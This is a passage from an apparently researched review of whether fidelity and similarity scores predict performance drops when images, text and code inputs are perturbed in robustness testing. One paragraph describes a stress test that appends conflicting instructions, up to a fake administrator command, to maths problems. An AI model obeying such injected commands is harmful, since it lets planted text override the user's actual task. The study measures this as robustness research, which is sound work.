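The reason is partly mathematical, because few configurations can dominate the most faithful ones and keep them off the front. If fidelity and drop were unrelated, the nth most faithful configuration would have a 1/n chance of being on the front, so half of the expected front would be among the 27 most faithful of the 1,296. A search that starts with faithful inputs therefore finds many front members early, even if fidelity doesn't predict the drop.

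However, a tester with only fidelity scores could not tell which of the visited configurations were on the front. A front member counts towards recall once the search has evaluated it, and Arif and colleagues could identify the front members because they had already measured every drop. If a search visited 400 configurations, including all 27 members of an image front, fewer than 7% of the visited configurations would be on the front. In the six-configuration example, B and C have fidelities of 0.90 and 0.85, and the tester would have to run the model to learn that B's drop is 0.04 and C's is 0.30.

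To pick out the front, the tester has to run the model on every visited configuration, so fidelity-only search needs as many measured drops as TESTNAV for the same number of visits. It does offer an order in which to measure them. A tester who can create all the altered inputs could get such an order without a genetic algorithm, by sorting the configurations by fidelity, and then measure the drops from the most faithful downwards. Ties aside, any configuration with a larger drop than all those before it is certain to be on the front. The tester could stop once people can no longer recognise the inputs. Arif and colleagues did not try this.

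### Simpler searches that measure the drop

TESTNAV's advantage is also uneven. Arif and colleagues compared it with random search and with two searches that scale drop and fidelity to run from 0 to 1 and use the smaller value as a single score. Greedy search moves to the best configuration one severity level away and restarts from a random point when none of these is better. The genetic algorithm creates new configurations as TESTNAV does but selects them by the single score. The table gives the area under the recall curve, with the best result in each row in bold.

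| Benchmark and fidelity score | TESTNAV | Greedy search | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, SSIM | **0.704** | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, KID | **0.686** | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| QQP, chrF | 0.646 | 0.638 | **0.693** | 0.526 |
| QQP, BERTScore | 0.651 | **0.782** | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 0.729 | 0.742 | **0.753** | 0.502 |
| HumanEval, BERTScore | 0.730 | **0.783** | 0.767 | 0.522 |
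| MBPP, chrF | **0.697** | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
| MBPP, BERTScore | 0.690 | **0.751** | 0.631 | 0.490 |

TESTNAV has the best result in three of the eight comparisons. Its lead is large on images but only 0.016 on MBPP with chrF. A difference that small could be chance, since random search should average 0.5 and its results range from 0.490 to 0.526. Across the six language and code comparisons, greedy search averages 0.73 and TESTNAV 0.69.

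Arif and colleagues attribute the pattern to the shape of the front, saying that TESTNAV helps when the front is broad. The number of configurations on the front does not predict when TESTNAV helps, because greedy search won on the largest front, which had 30 configurations (MBPP with BERTScore).

TESTNAV found complete fronts up to 2.15 times faster than the other searches that found them. It needed between 35.8% and 89.3% of the configurations, or about 460 to 1,160. Testing configurations in random order would require 92% to 97% of them on average to find every member of fronts of these sizes, so TESTNAV saves little at the upper end of its range. A tester with a new model also doesn't know the true front, so they can't tell when the search has found all of it.

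The choice of settings also favoured TESTNAV. Arif and colleagues tried 64 combinations of population size and two other settings on the same four benchmarks, in 5,120 runs, and kept the one that most often recovered at least 99.9% of the front. The genetic algorithm compared with TESTNAV ran with the same settings. Other testers could not tune the search this way, because it requires knowing the true front in advance.

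### The missing correlations

Arif and colleagues do not report a correlation between degradation and either fidelity or any of the seven scores, and the sizes of the fronts are too rough to estimate one. The proxy test also covers only one dataset and one image classifier, so it gives no evidence about coverage or uncertainty scores for language and code models.

Researchers could answer much of this from the exhaustive measurements without running any tested model again. The measurements include the drop and two fidelity scores for all 1,296 configurations on each benchmark, which is enough to calculate the correlations over the whole space and within each perturbation type. To do the same for the seven scores, researchers would first have to compute them for every Tiny-ImageNet configuration that the searches didn't visit. Arif and colleagues say their code and data are in an anonymised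 online repository, but as of early October 2026 there appears to be no independent replication or published reply.

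## Do image scores predict loss of accuracy?

In most tests, image scores designed to match human judgement predict loss of accuracy only weakly or moderately. The better ones, such as LPIPS, do fairly well when a distortion covers the whole picture and the model is locating objects. Scores trained on the responses of vision models do better still, but collecting those responses requires running many models on many altered pictures.

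### With and without the original

Full-reference scores compare a picture with its original. SSIM and LPIPS are full-reference scores, and so is PSNR, which converts the pixel error to decibels:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / RMS distance).

An RMS distance of 20 gives a PSNR of 22.1 dB, and a smaller distance gives a higher PSNR. No-reference scores estimate quality from the altered picture alone, using signs of damage such as noise or blur, so they suit large collections of photographs that have no clean versions.

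A robustness tester always has the original image, so a full-reference score such as SSIM or LPIPS is the natural choice. Weak results for no-reference scores don't prove that full-reference scores would fail too, because a no-reference score may indicate blur in a soft but unaltered photograph, whereas every unaltered picture gets a perfect full-reference score.

### Four no-reference scores on ImageNet-C

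In *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, Drenkow and Unberath (2025) tested four no-reference scores on ImageNet-C. CLIP-IQA and ARNIQA use pretrained neural networks, BRISQUE uses pixel statistics, and total variation adds up the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. For each of the 75 pairs of corruption type and severity, they averaged each score over 50,000 images and compared the averages with the accuracy of three classifiers. A classifier's accuracy on clean images is the same for all 75 pairs, so the pair with the lowest accuracy also has the largest drop.

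The table gives the size of each Spearman correlation, ignoring its sign.

| Score | ResNet34 | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| BRISQUE | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| ARNIQA | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

With 75 points, a correlation below about 0.23 could easily arise by chance, so total variation and ARNIQA show no reliable relation with accuracy. The highest correlation, for CLIP-IQA with ResNet34, has a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.64. All these correlations pool 15 corruption types, so a score could still rank the five severities within each type correctly. Drenkow and Unberath don't report correlations for single types.

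They also tried to predict whether a classifier would get each individual picture right. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a correctly classified picture ranks above a misclassified one when both are drawn at random. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the four scores gave 0.48 to 0.60. Separate predictors fitted for each of the 1,000 labels averaged only 0.57.

### A classifier's confidence as a score

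Drenkow and Unberath then replaced the no-reference scores with the confidence of a trained classifier, such as the highest probability it gives to any label. The table shows how closely the ranking of the 75 pairs by a classifier's average confidence matched their ranking by its own accuracy or another classifier's.

| Accuracy of | Confidence of ResNet34 | Confidence of ConvNeXt-B | Confidence of Swin-B |
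|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Swin-B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

These correlations are much more favourable to uncertainty scores than the earlier studies were to coverage. DeepGini uses the same output probabilities, so its average over a test set might rank corruptions about as well, although Drenkow and Unberath did not test it. When the labels are known, though, using such a score instead of measuring accuracy saves little work for the tested model itself.

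The results across models are more useful. Confidence scores from ResNet34, the oldest of the three networks, ranked corruptions by Swin-B's accuracy better than Swin-B's own confidence scores did. To find out which corruptions are likely to harm a large classifier, a tester could therefore run one that needs less compute.

Their final score, ZSCLIP-IQA, uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, so it doesn't need a classifier trained for the task. It compares each picture with all 1,000 ImageNet label names, converts the similarities into probabilities and uses the highest probability as the score. Averaged over each corruption and severity, the score had Spearman correlations of 0.94 to 0.96 with the accuracy of the three classifiers. A version using entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, reached 0.90 to 0.95, and one using the highest raw similarity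 reached 0.74 to 0.82.

Like ZSCLIP-IQA, CLIP-IQA uses CLIP, but its highest correlation was 0.43. CLIP-IQA rates how good a picture looks, while ZSCLIP-IQA measures how clearly it fits one of the labels. Drenkow and Unberath argue on causal grounds that any score with no link to the task should predict accuracy loss poorly, whether or not it compares the image with the original. However, they did not test full-reference scores, which make that comparison.

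ZSCLIP-IQA was much worse at predicting individual failures, with a best AUC of 0.69. Some versions scored about 0.35, worse than guessing, but reversing their predictions would give about 0.65, so the fitted predictor may be at fault. In a more realistic test, Drenkow and Unberath corrupted only 1% to 20% of the images, at severities 1 to 3. The average AUC was 0.64 for ZSCLIP-IQA and 0.57 for CLIP-IQA.

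Averaging over 50,000 pictures removes most of the variation between them and leaves the effect of the corruption. A score can therefore rank corruptions almost perfectly even if it barely predicts which pictures a model will get wrong. This is encouraging for a tester who wants to rank configurations, because each configuration's drop in accuracy is also an average.

### Full-reference scores and 75 vision models

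*Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (Wang, Zhang and Lin, 2025) introduced MIQD-2.5M, a database that gives direct evidence on full-reference scores. It contains 250 altered versions of each of 10,000 pictures. Each version has one of ten distortion types and one of 25 severity patterns, which set separate levels for the main object and the background. Wang and colleagues ran 40 classifiers on the ImageNet half of the pictures. On the other half, they ran 20 object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, and 15 segmentation models, which trace outlines.

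Each altered picture has two labels. Accuracy measures how well the models' answers match the correct answer, and consistency measures how well they match the models' own answers on the original picture. Both are averages over the models for one task, with better models given more weight.

For example, suppose four equally weighted classifiers label a picture of a dog. Three label the original "dog" and one labels it "wolf". After the picture is blurred, two label it "dog", one labels it "fox" and one still labels it "wolf". Accuracy is now 0.50, consistency is 0.75 and the performance drop is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. If the classifier that output "wolf" had switched to "fox", consistency would have fallen to 0.50 but the drop would have stayed the same.

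Each cell in the next table gives two Spearman correlations across individual altered pictures, the first with accuracy and the second with consistency. VSI is a full-reference score that gives more weight to the parts of a picture that attract attention. DISTS compares network activations, as LPIPS does. HyperIQA and MANIQA are no-reference networks trained on human ratings. Wang and colleagues trained the models in the last four rows, including their own RA-MIQA, on MIQD-2.5M itself.

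| Score | Classification | Detection | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.22 / 0.37 | 0.22 / 0.38 |
| SSIM | 0.25 / 0.37 | 0.34 / 0.51 | 0.33 / 0.52 |
| VSI | 0.30 / 0.44 | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.37 / 0.58 |
| LPIPS | 0.27 / 0.39 | 0.41 / 0.62 | 0.40 / 0.63 |
| DISTS | 0.33 / 0.47 | 0.41 / 0.62 | 0.41 / 0.63 |
| HyperIQA | 0.21 / 0.30 | 0.36 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.51 |
| MANIQA | 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.38 / 0.50 | 0.38 / 0.51 |
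| *Trained ResNet-50* | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.83 | 0.69 / 0.83 |
| *Trained EfficientNet-B5* | 0.56 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.84 | 0.69 / 0.84 |
| *Trained ViT-small* | 0.58 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.85 |
| *RA-MIQA* | 0.66 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.74 / 0.86 |

Every score tracks consistency better than accuracy. One reason is that some pictures are hard even before they are altered, and a similarity score doesn't reflect this because it is the same for every unaltered picture. A perturbation test uses the same pictures in every configuration, so their original difficulty affects every configuration equally. The consistency figures are therefore the better guide for a robustness tester, though they also include changes from one wrong answer to another.

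The trained models are also at a disadvantage because they are no-reference scores, computed without the original image. They still beat every full-reference score in the table, so having the original helps less than being trained to predict what vision models do.

Other models' answers predict which pictures will cause errors far better than any image score in the table, even RA-MIQA. To check their labels, Wang and colleagues repeatedly split the models for each task into groups of 80% and 20% and compared the two groups' scores for each picture. For classification, the groups' accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.66 for RA-MIQA.

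These correlations cannot be compared directly with those for ImageNet-C, where each point was an average over 50,000 pictures. None of the studies in this section reports how well average SSIM or LPIPS ranks whole configurations by their performance drop, which testers would most like to know. Average scores can rank configurations far better than individual scores rank pictures, as with ZSCLIP-IQA, but they can also rank them poorly, as with ARNIQA and total variation.

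### Damage to the object or the background

Most images in MIQD-2.5M have unequal damage to the object and the background, whereas ordinary perturbations such as blur or fog affect the whole image. The next table separates these cases. The correlations appear to use a composite of accuracy and consistency.

| Task and score | Whole picture | Mainly the object | Mainly the background |
|---|---|---|---|
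| Classification, SSIM | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Classification, LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Classification, DISTS | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Classification, RA-MIQA | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Detection, SSIM | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Detection, LPIPS | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Detection, DISTS | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Detection, RA-MIQA | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

When the distortion level is the same across the whole image, LPIPS reaches 0.73 for detection and 0.74 for segmentation, with ten distortion types combined. These are respectable figures for a score that was not trained on the tested models' responses. This column is the relevant one for testers who use only ordinary perturbations, and the image scores do better in it than in the overall results.

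SSIM can wrongly predict which of two pictures will cause a failure. One picture with even, moderate distortion had an SSIM of only 0.32, yet the classifiers' accuracy and consistency were both about 0.98. Another had an SSIM of 0.81 because its background was almost intact, but its object had the strongest level of distortion and the detectors scored about 0.05.

Medical imaging has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) shows a brain scan with an artificial lesion added. An AI reconstruction of a scan recorded eight times faster than normal lost the lesion but had a smaller pixel error than a conventional reconstruction that kept it.

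They also describe a study of liver scans in which human readers gave AI-processed, low-dose scans a slightly better average rating than standard ones, 3.6 against 3.4 out of 5. However, the readers found only 136 of 161 tumours in the processed scans, compared with 159 in the standard ones. Part of this loss may come from the lower dose rather than the AI processing, but in either case the higher-rated scans were worse for finding tumours.

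### Stronger correlations in a second database

The Machine Preference Database gives more favourable results. Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment*, built it from 30,000 pairs of original and distorted pictures, and it has 2.25 million annotations and covers seven tasks and 30 models. They still concluded that current scores "cannot accurately characterize machine preferences".

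*ML-CLIPSim* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2026) later tested several full-reference scores on this database, including its own score of the same name. The table gives each score's Spearman correlation.

| Score | Natural photographs | Screen content | AI-generated pictures | Mild distortion | Severe distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
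| LPIPS | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| DISTS | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| ML-CLIPSim | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The conclusion of Li and colleagues looks too strong, at least for DISTS, which has a correlation of 0.82 on natural photographs. DISTS also does fairly well on mild distortions, which matter most to a tester looking for failures on recognisable inputs. Its correlation is lower within each severity group than for natural photographs at all severities, probably in part because each group covers a narrower range.

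The correlation between image scores and loss of accuracy varies a lot with the task. For DISTS, it is 0.78 when models write captions but only 0.45 when they answer open questions about a picture. An open question may depend on one small detail, such as the number on a bus, while a caption usually depends on larger objects that stay recognizable under more distortion.

DISTS did much worse on MIQD-2.5M, where its correlation with consistency in classification was 0.47. The two databases use different tests. According to Wang and colleagues, the Machine Preference Database measures consistency and assumes that distortion is uniform across the image. Within MIQD-2.5M, correlations were also higher for consistency and for uniform distortion. For a robustness tester who blurs whole images, the Machine Preference Database results may be more relevant, although consistency isn't the same as a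 drop in accuracy.

### Pictures with equal pixel error

Ding and colleagues also compared distorted pictures of similar fidelity, which a useful proxy has to tell apart on the Pareto front. They made 66 distorted versions of each of 2,000 pictures, then paired versions of the same picture whose PSNR differed by at most 0.5 dB, or about 6% in RMS pixel error.

Seven models then processed both versions in each pair. Each version's vote share was the fraction of models whose output it changed less than the other version did. If five of the seven outputs changed less under the first version, its vote share was 5/7, or 0.71. This procedure produced 327,241 pairs.

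| Score | Correlation with the vote | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.03 | 62% |
| MS-SSIM | 0.50 | 73% |
| DISTS | 0.67 | 77% |
| CLIPScore | 0.70 | 80% |
| LPIPS | 0.71 | 80% |
| ML-CLIPSim | 0.79 | 83% |

PSNR predicts poorly here because the pairs were chosen to have almost equal PSNR. LPIPS still helps considerably in predicting which version will lower the models' accuracy more. Using one similarity score for both objectives puts every configuration on the Pareto front, but a tester might avoid this by measuring fidelity with one score and estimating the accuracy drop with another.

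The evidence for this approach is limited because PSNR is as poor a measure of fidelity as the RMS distance it is computed from. Two images with the same PSNR can look very different, which makes them easier to separate with LPIPS. Ding and colleagues did not test pairs matched on SSIM or LPIPS, whose remaining differences might be much harder to predict.

### Within one distortion type

Within a single perturbation type, a similarity score should usually rank severities in the same order as accuracy does, since stronger blur, for example, normally lowers both SSIM and accuracy. But the tester already knows this order from the severity levels. The score adds information only if it predicts how large each drop in accuracy will be, and the tester has to measure some drops before fitting such a prediction.

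Ranking individual pictures within one type is harder. In MIQD-2.5M, RA-MIQA's correlation for classification ranged from 0.62 for changes in contrast to 0.77 for pixelation and averaged 0.69 over the ten types, compared with 0.70 for all types together. For detection, it ranged from 0.66 for fog to 0.89 for pixelation and averaged 0.78, compared with 0.81 for all types together. The average correlation was no higher within types, so mixing them is probably not the main source of RA-MIQA's errors. Wang and colleagues don't give results by type for SSIM, LPIPS or the other human-oriented scores.

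Fog and contrast change a whole picture without necessarily destroying the shapes that a model needs. Noise and pixelation damage fine detail more directly, which Wang and colleagues suggest makes their effects more predictable. The researchers also found that their trained models made better predictions for severe distortions than for slight ones, which affect vision models less consistently. The predictions are therefore less reliable for the slight distortions that matter most to a tester looking for large drops on faithful inputs.

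Results for compression are mixed, even though a tester can vary file size smoothly and the damage comes from one process. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Marie and colleagues of segmentation on compressed pictures, which found only a weak correlation between human-oriented scores and performance within blocks of a picture. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, RA-MIQA had a correlation of 0.64 for JPEG compression in classification, one of its lower results, but 0.81 in detection.

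Similarity scores have been more successful as training targets for compression. Ding and colleagues trained one compression network with several scores and measured the file size each version needed to reach a given level of task performance. For classification, training with MS-SSIM reduced file size by 12.6% compared with training on squared pixel error, LPIPS reduced it by 46.8%, and ML-CLIPSim reduced it by 76.1%. Since the classifier performed equally well on the smaller files, training with LPIPS must have preserved more of the information it used than training on pixel error did.

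The exact savings need some caution because the classifier in this test was CLIP, the network on which ML-CLIPSim depends, which favours ML-CLIPSim. For DINO, a detector that was not among the seven voting models, ML-CLIPSim still reduced file size by 62.9%. LPIPS was less reliable, reducing file size by 37.7% for DINO but increasing it by 54.0% for YOLO, another detector, on the same pictures. A score that works well for one model may therefore not suit another.

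### Image metrics in driving simulation

Simulated roads look artificial, so testers of driving systems may use a neural network to make the images more realistic before feeding them to the driving model. Testers also use image scores to compare these networks. If a score predicted which network leads to the most realistic driving behaviour, they would not need to compare that behaviour with results on real roads.

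Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving Testing*, examined 13 image scores, including SSIM, PSNR and KID. They used two image translation networks, pix2pix and CycleGAN, and two tasks, vehicle detection and lane keeping. For vehicle detection, they had 1,064 matching pairs of real and simulated images. They compared the scores with the models' prediction errors, the models' confidence and the parts of the image that influenced the models' answers.

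The existing scores did not consistently agree with the models' behaviour, and which translation network was better depended on the task. Lambertenghi and Stocco then adjusted neural-network-based scores to each task. These adjusted scores correlated more strongly with the models' behaviour than any existing score did, for both tasks and both translation networks.

The comparison is limited because translation and perturbation change images differently. A translation network may remove or add a car, whereas blur acts on the whole picture in a known way. The study is still useful because it tests KID, one of the two image fidelity scores in *TESTNAV*, in a setting where the model's behaviour is what matters. It gives no reason to expect KID to predict a performance drop.

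### What trained scores cost

Trained scores move part of the work to an earlier stage. Labeling MIQD-2.5M took 50 million classifier runs and about 44 million detector and segmentation model runs. The total of about 94 million is more than seven times the 12.96 million inferences that a complete *TESTNAV* image test takes for one model. Training a score could be worthwhile if many testers reuse it, but it makes no sense for a team with only one or two models to test.

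ML-CLIPSim needed fewer runs, just under a million, for its seven voting models. Its design also explains why it needed so little training:

ML-CLIPSim = η × patch similarity + (1 − η) × whole-picture similarity.

CLIP divides each picture into patches and represents every patch at 12 successive layers. The score compares matching patches in the original and the altered picture, averages the results within each layer, and then combines the layers. Training leaves CLIP unchanged and adjusts only four numbers: one weight for each of three groups of layers, and a number that determines η.

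These four numbers hardly improved the score. Whole-picture similarity alone correlated at 0.70 with the models' votes. Adding the patches, with equal weights for all layers, raised the correlation to 0.79, and the full version was less than 0.01 better. Almost all of the improvement came from comparing patches, which a tester could do without collecting any votes. Some scores of this kind may not need labels that take as much work to produce as RA-MIQA's.

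RA-MIQA runs a small vision network and a second network that analyses image regions, so, like LPIPS, it saves time only when the tested model takes much longer to run. Because it predicts the average response of many models, it is no better than SSIM at distinguishing a robust classifier from a fragile one.

Trained scores may also fail under conditions they weren't trained on. MIQD-2.5M uses different original pictures for training and validation, but the same ten distortion types, so its results don't show how RA-MIQA would handle a new type, such as speckle noise. When Wang and colleagues trained RA-MIQA on detection, its correlation with the composite score for that task was 0.81, but when they trained it on classification instead, the correlation was only 0.54. DISTS reached 0.53 on detection without training on model responses. The version of RA-MIQA trained on detection reached 0.81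 on segmentation but only 0.46 on classification.

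## Do text scores predict failures of language and code models?

Text similarity scores don't reliably predict which changes will make a language or code model fail. Replacing two colons with spaces shifted one model's accuracy by 78 percentage points, while padding maths problems with extra sentences hardly affected two of four more recent models. The same altered text can also harm one model and leave another unaffected, which a score computed from the text alone cannot show. The evidence is less direct than for images, because most of these studies don't report a correlation between text similarity and the drop in performance.

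### Comparing the loss in the input with the loss in the output

Michel and colleagues, who compared chrF with human ratings of meaning, also proposed a rule for deciding when a perturbation has exposed a fault in a translation system. A different translation is not a fault if the meaning of the input changed just as much. They first calculate the relative loss in the output,

d = (s_clean − s_perturbed) / s_clean,

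where s_clean is the similarity between a reference translation and the system's translation of the original sentence, and s_perturbed is the same for the altered sentence. If the translation improves, d is 0. The perturbation counts as successful if

s_input + d > 1,

where s_input is the similarity between the original and altered inputs. This is the same as d > 1 − s_input, so the output has to lose more than the input did.

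The table gives average results for one French-to-English system, with chrF as the similarity score. Each attack changes three words, based on estimates of which replacements would do the most damage.

| Allowed replacements | Input similarity | Output loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.732 | 0.247 | 0.979 |
| One of the 10 words with the closest embeddings | 0.779 | 0.186 | 0.965 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.870 | 0.218 | 1.088 |

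Unrestricted replacement damages the output the most, but it fails the rule because it also changes the input the most. Only the letter swaps pass. A tester needs both input similarity and output loss to apply the rule, and would pick the wrong attack from output loss alone. The sum also assumes that a given loss of similarity matters equally in the input and the output. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both quantities and suggest the sum only when a single number is needed.

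Their full results cover 12 systems, and in all of them unrestricted replacement changed the input most and damaged the output most. Letter swaps always changed the input less than replacement with a neighbouring word did, but they damaged the output more in nine systems. chrF therefore ranks 27 of the 36 pairs of attacks correctly by damage, an average Kendall correlation of 0.5.

The three systems where chrF got every pair right all split words into smaller parts. A system that handles only whole words has no entry for a misspelling such as "Puorquoi", so a small edit can make the whole word unrecognizable to it. For two French systems that differ only in this respect, letter swaps gave nearly the same input similarity (0.87 and 0.88), but the output loss was 0.218 with whole words and 0.179 with word parts.

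Individual sentences can depart much further from the trend. In one example, the altered sentence had a chrF of 0.81 and the translation lost 84% of its score. In another, the chrF was 0.54 and the translation lost none of its score.

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that researchers have since used such scores as rewards for programs that learn to generate perturbations. Using the scores this way makes invalid labels more likely.

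### Surface change and stability in four recent models

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered 100 school maths problems to make 4,473 tests, and recorded both the size of each change and whether the model still answered correctly. The four models tested were o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open-weight Phi-4-mini. None is a current frontier model, but all are much newer than the translation systems.

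The size of a change, or its magnitude, is

magnitude = 1 − 2M/T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. Stability is accuracy weighted by magnitude:

stability = Σ(correctness × magnitude) / Σ magnitude.

Suppose a model answers correctly after changes of magnitude 0.1 and 0.2 but fails after one of 0.5. Its accuracy is 2/3, or 0.67, but its stability is 0.3/0.8, or 0.38. If failures were equally common at all magnitudes, the two figures would be about the same.

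The table gives each model's accuracy on the unaltered problems and then its stability under the six families of perturbation that do not change the correct answer.

| Family | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unaltered problems* | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 |
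| Formatting | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| On-topic padding | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.692 | 0.561 |

All four models received the same tests, but padding lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by about 25 points, while the other three lost at most about one point or improved. Misspellings, by contrast, lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 25 points and GPT-4o mini's by only four.

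Within a family, larger changes rarely led to a collapse, which Golsefid defines as accuracy below 80% of the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. The first five families each have five severity levels based on magnitude. In 17 of the 20 combinations of these families with the four models, the model never collapsed, even at the highest level. In one of the three exceptions, GPT-4o mini collapsed at the lowest level, after a few irrelevant sentences. Accuracy may still have fallen gradually in the other 17, since a small decline would not cross the 80% threshold.

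Pooling the families gives a misleading impression of severity. Across all tests, o4-mini's accuracy falls from 0.98 on unaltered problems to 0.65 at level 5. Level 5 includes questions from a seventh family, which have an impossible premise, so the correct response is to say that they have no answer. The three commercial models recognised only 7% to 8% of these questions, and Golsefid attributes the sharp fall mainly to this family.

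Magnitude also poorly predicts which family does more harm. Appending a 60-character conflicting instruction to a 300-character problem gives a magnitude of 0.09, while doubling the problem's length with padding gives 0.33. Yet for the two strongest models, conflicting instructions were the most harmful of the six families and padding had almost no effect. Golsefid set the severity of conflicting instructions by how forceful they were, from a mild suggestion to a command supposedly from an administrator, not by magnitude. It is debatable whether a model that obeys such a command has made a mistake, so some of these failures may be disagreements about the correct label.

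Golsefid doesn't report the correlation between magnitude and correctness, either overall or within families. The tests are public, so another researcher could calculate the magnitudes, but would also need the models' answers.

### Small formatting changes

The most striking examples of small changes with large effects come from models that are now old. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, mostly for LLaMA-2 models. The table shows four single changes, each on a different task.

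| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Remove the spaces after "input::" and "output::" | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| Put "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" in lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| Put "Passage" and "Answer" in capitals | 37.2% | 44.1% |

The usual form of chrF ignores spaces, so it gives the second change a perfect similarity of 1, even though accuracy moved by 20 points. The third change altered 13 letters but moved accuracy by only half as much. These examples were selected, but Sclar and colleagues also tested randomly chosen single changes. Of these, 24% shifted accuracy by at least five points when the model's answer had to match the expected text, and 11% did when the probabilities of the permitted answers were compared instead.

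They also tested whether an intermediate format gives intermediate accuracy. They started from one format, made a single change to get a second, and made another to get a third. If accuracy varied smoothly with formatting, it should often rise with both changes or fall with both. They tried 300 such sequences on each of 24 tasks and found this pattern in 32.4% of sequences for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others.

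Three unrelated numbers would rise twice or fall twice in a third of cases, because two of their six possible orders do so. Even a random walk, in which each change adds an independent random gain or loss, would do so about half the time. The result suggests that the accuracy of one format is a very poor predictor of its neighbours' accuracy. Measurement noise may explain some of this, because each accuracy came from only 250 items and most single changes had small effects.

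A format that suits one model may not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, switching to another format reversed the result by at least two points 14% of the time. Sclar and colleagues conclude that formats may not be good or bad in themselves. If so, no text score could rank them correctly for every model.

A measure based on the model's internal representations did somewhat better. Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a prompt's format from LLaMA-2-7B's internal representation of the prompt. The model's accuracy tended to vary more between formats on tasks where the classifier could easily tell them apart, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.56 in two settings. This could help a tester find tasks that are sensitive to format, but it doesn't identify which format is harmful.

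Formatting changes seem to affect newer models less. In Golsefid's tests, they lowered only GPT-4o mini's accuracy, by about eight points, while the other three models scored slightly higher than on the unaltered problems. The comparison with Sclar and colleagues is loose because they used classification tasks with worked examples, whereas Golsefid used maths problems without worked examples.

### Finding the worst wording in advance

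A tester may only need to find the most harmful wording of a question, not predict the size of every drop. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried this with several equivalent wordings of each question. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the best and worst wordings differed by 45.48 percentage points, and performance with the worst was only 9.38%. Cao and colleagues found no shortcut for identifying the worst wording.

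The predictors that failed included perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, and a related score based on only the least likely tokens. Patterns in the model's internal activations and the model's own preference among the wordings also failed. Part of the 45-point gap may be inherently unpredictable, because picking the best and worst of several answers produces a gap even if the wording affects each answer more or less at random.

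*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) reports a more favourable result with data from the same benchmark. It used 100 questions with 10 paraphrases each, and a separate model rated the answers of Llama-2-13b-chat. The worst paraphrase tended to be relatively far from the original question in Llama's hidden states, its internal activations as it reads the prompt. Greater distance was also associated with a greater loss of quality.

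Unlike chrF, this distance depends on the tested model, so it can differ between a robust model and a fragile one. The tester has to run the model on each prompt but not generate an answer. However, the result comes from one model released in 2023, and the method needs access to the activations, as coverage scores do.

### Altered examples in the prompt

Prompts often include worked examples to show the model what to do. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered these examples but left the final question unchanged. Each altered example was still correct for its task. For logic questions (ProverQA), they added distracting facts and shuffled the premises, which left the answers the same. For sentiment classification (SST-2), they reversed a sentence's sentiment, for example by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and updated its label.

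The table shows how similar the altered examples are to the originals, alongside Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy when none or all of the examples were altered. Cosine similarity compares sentence embeddings, and trigram overlap counts shared three-token sequences.

| Task | Cosine similarity | Trigram overlap | None altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.919 | 0.711 | 98.2% | 66.0% |
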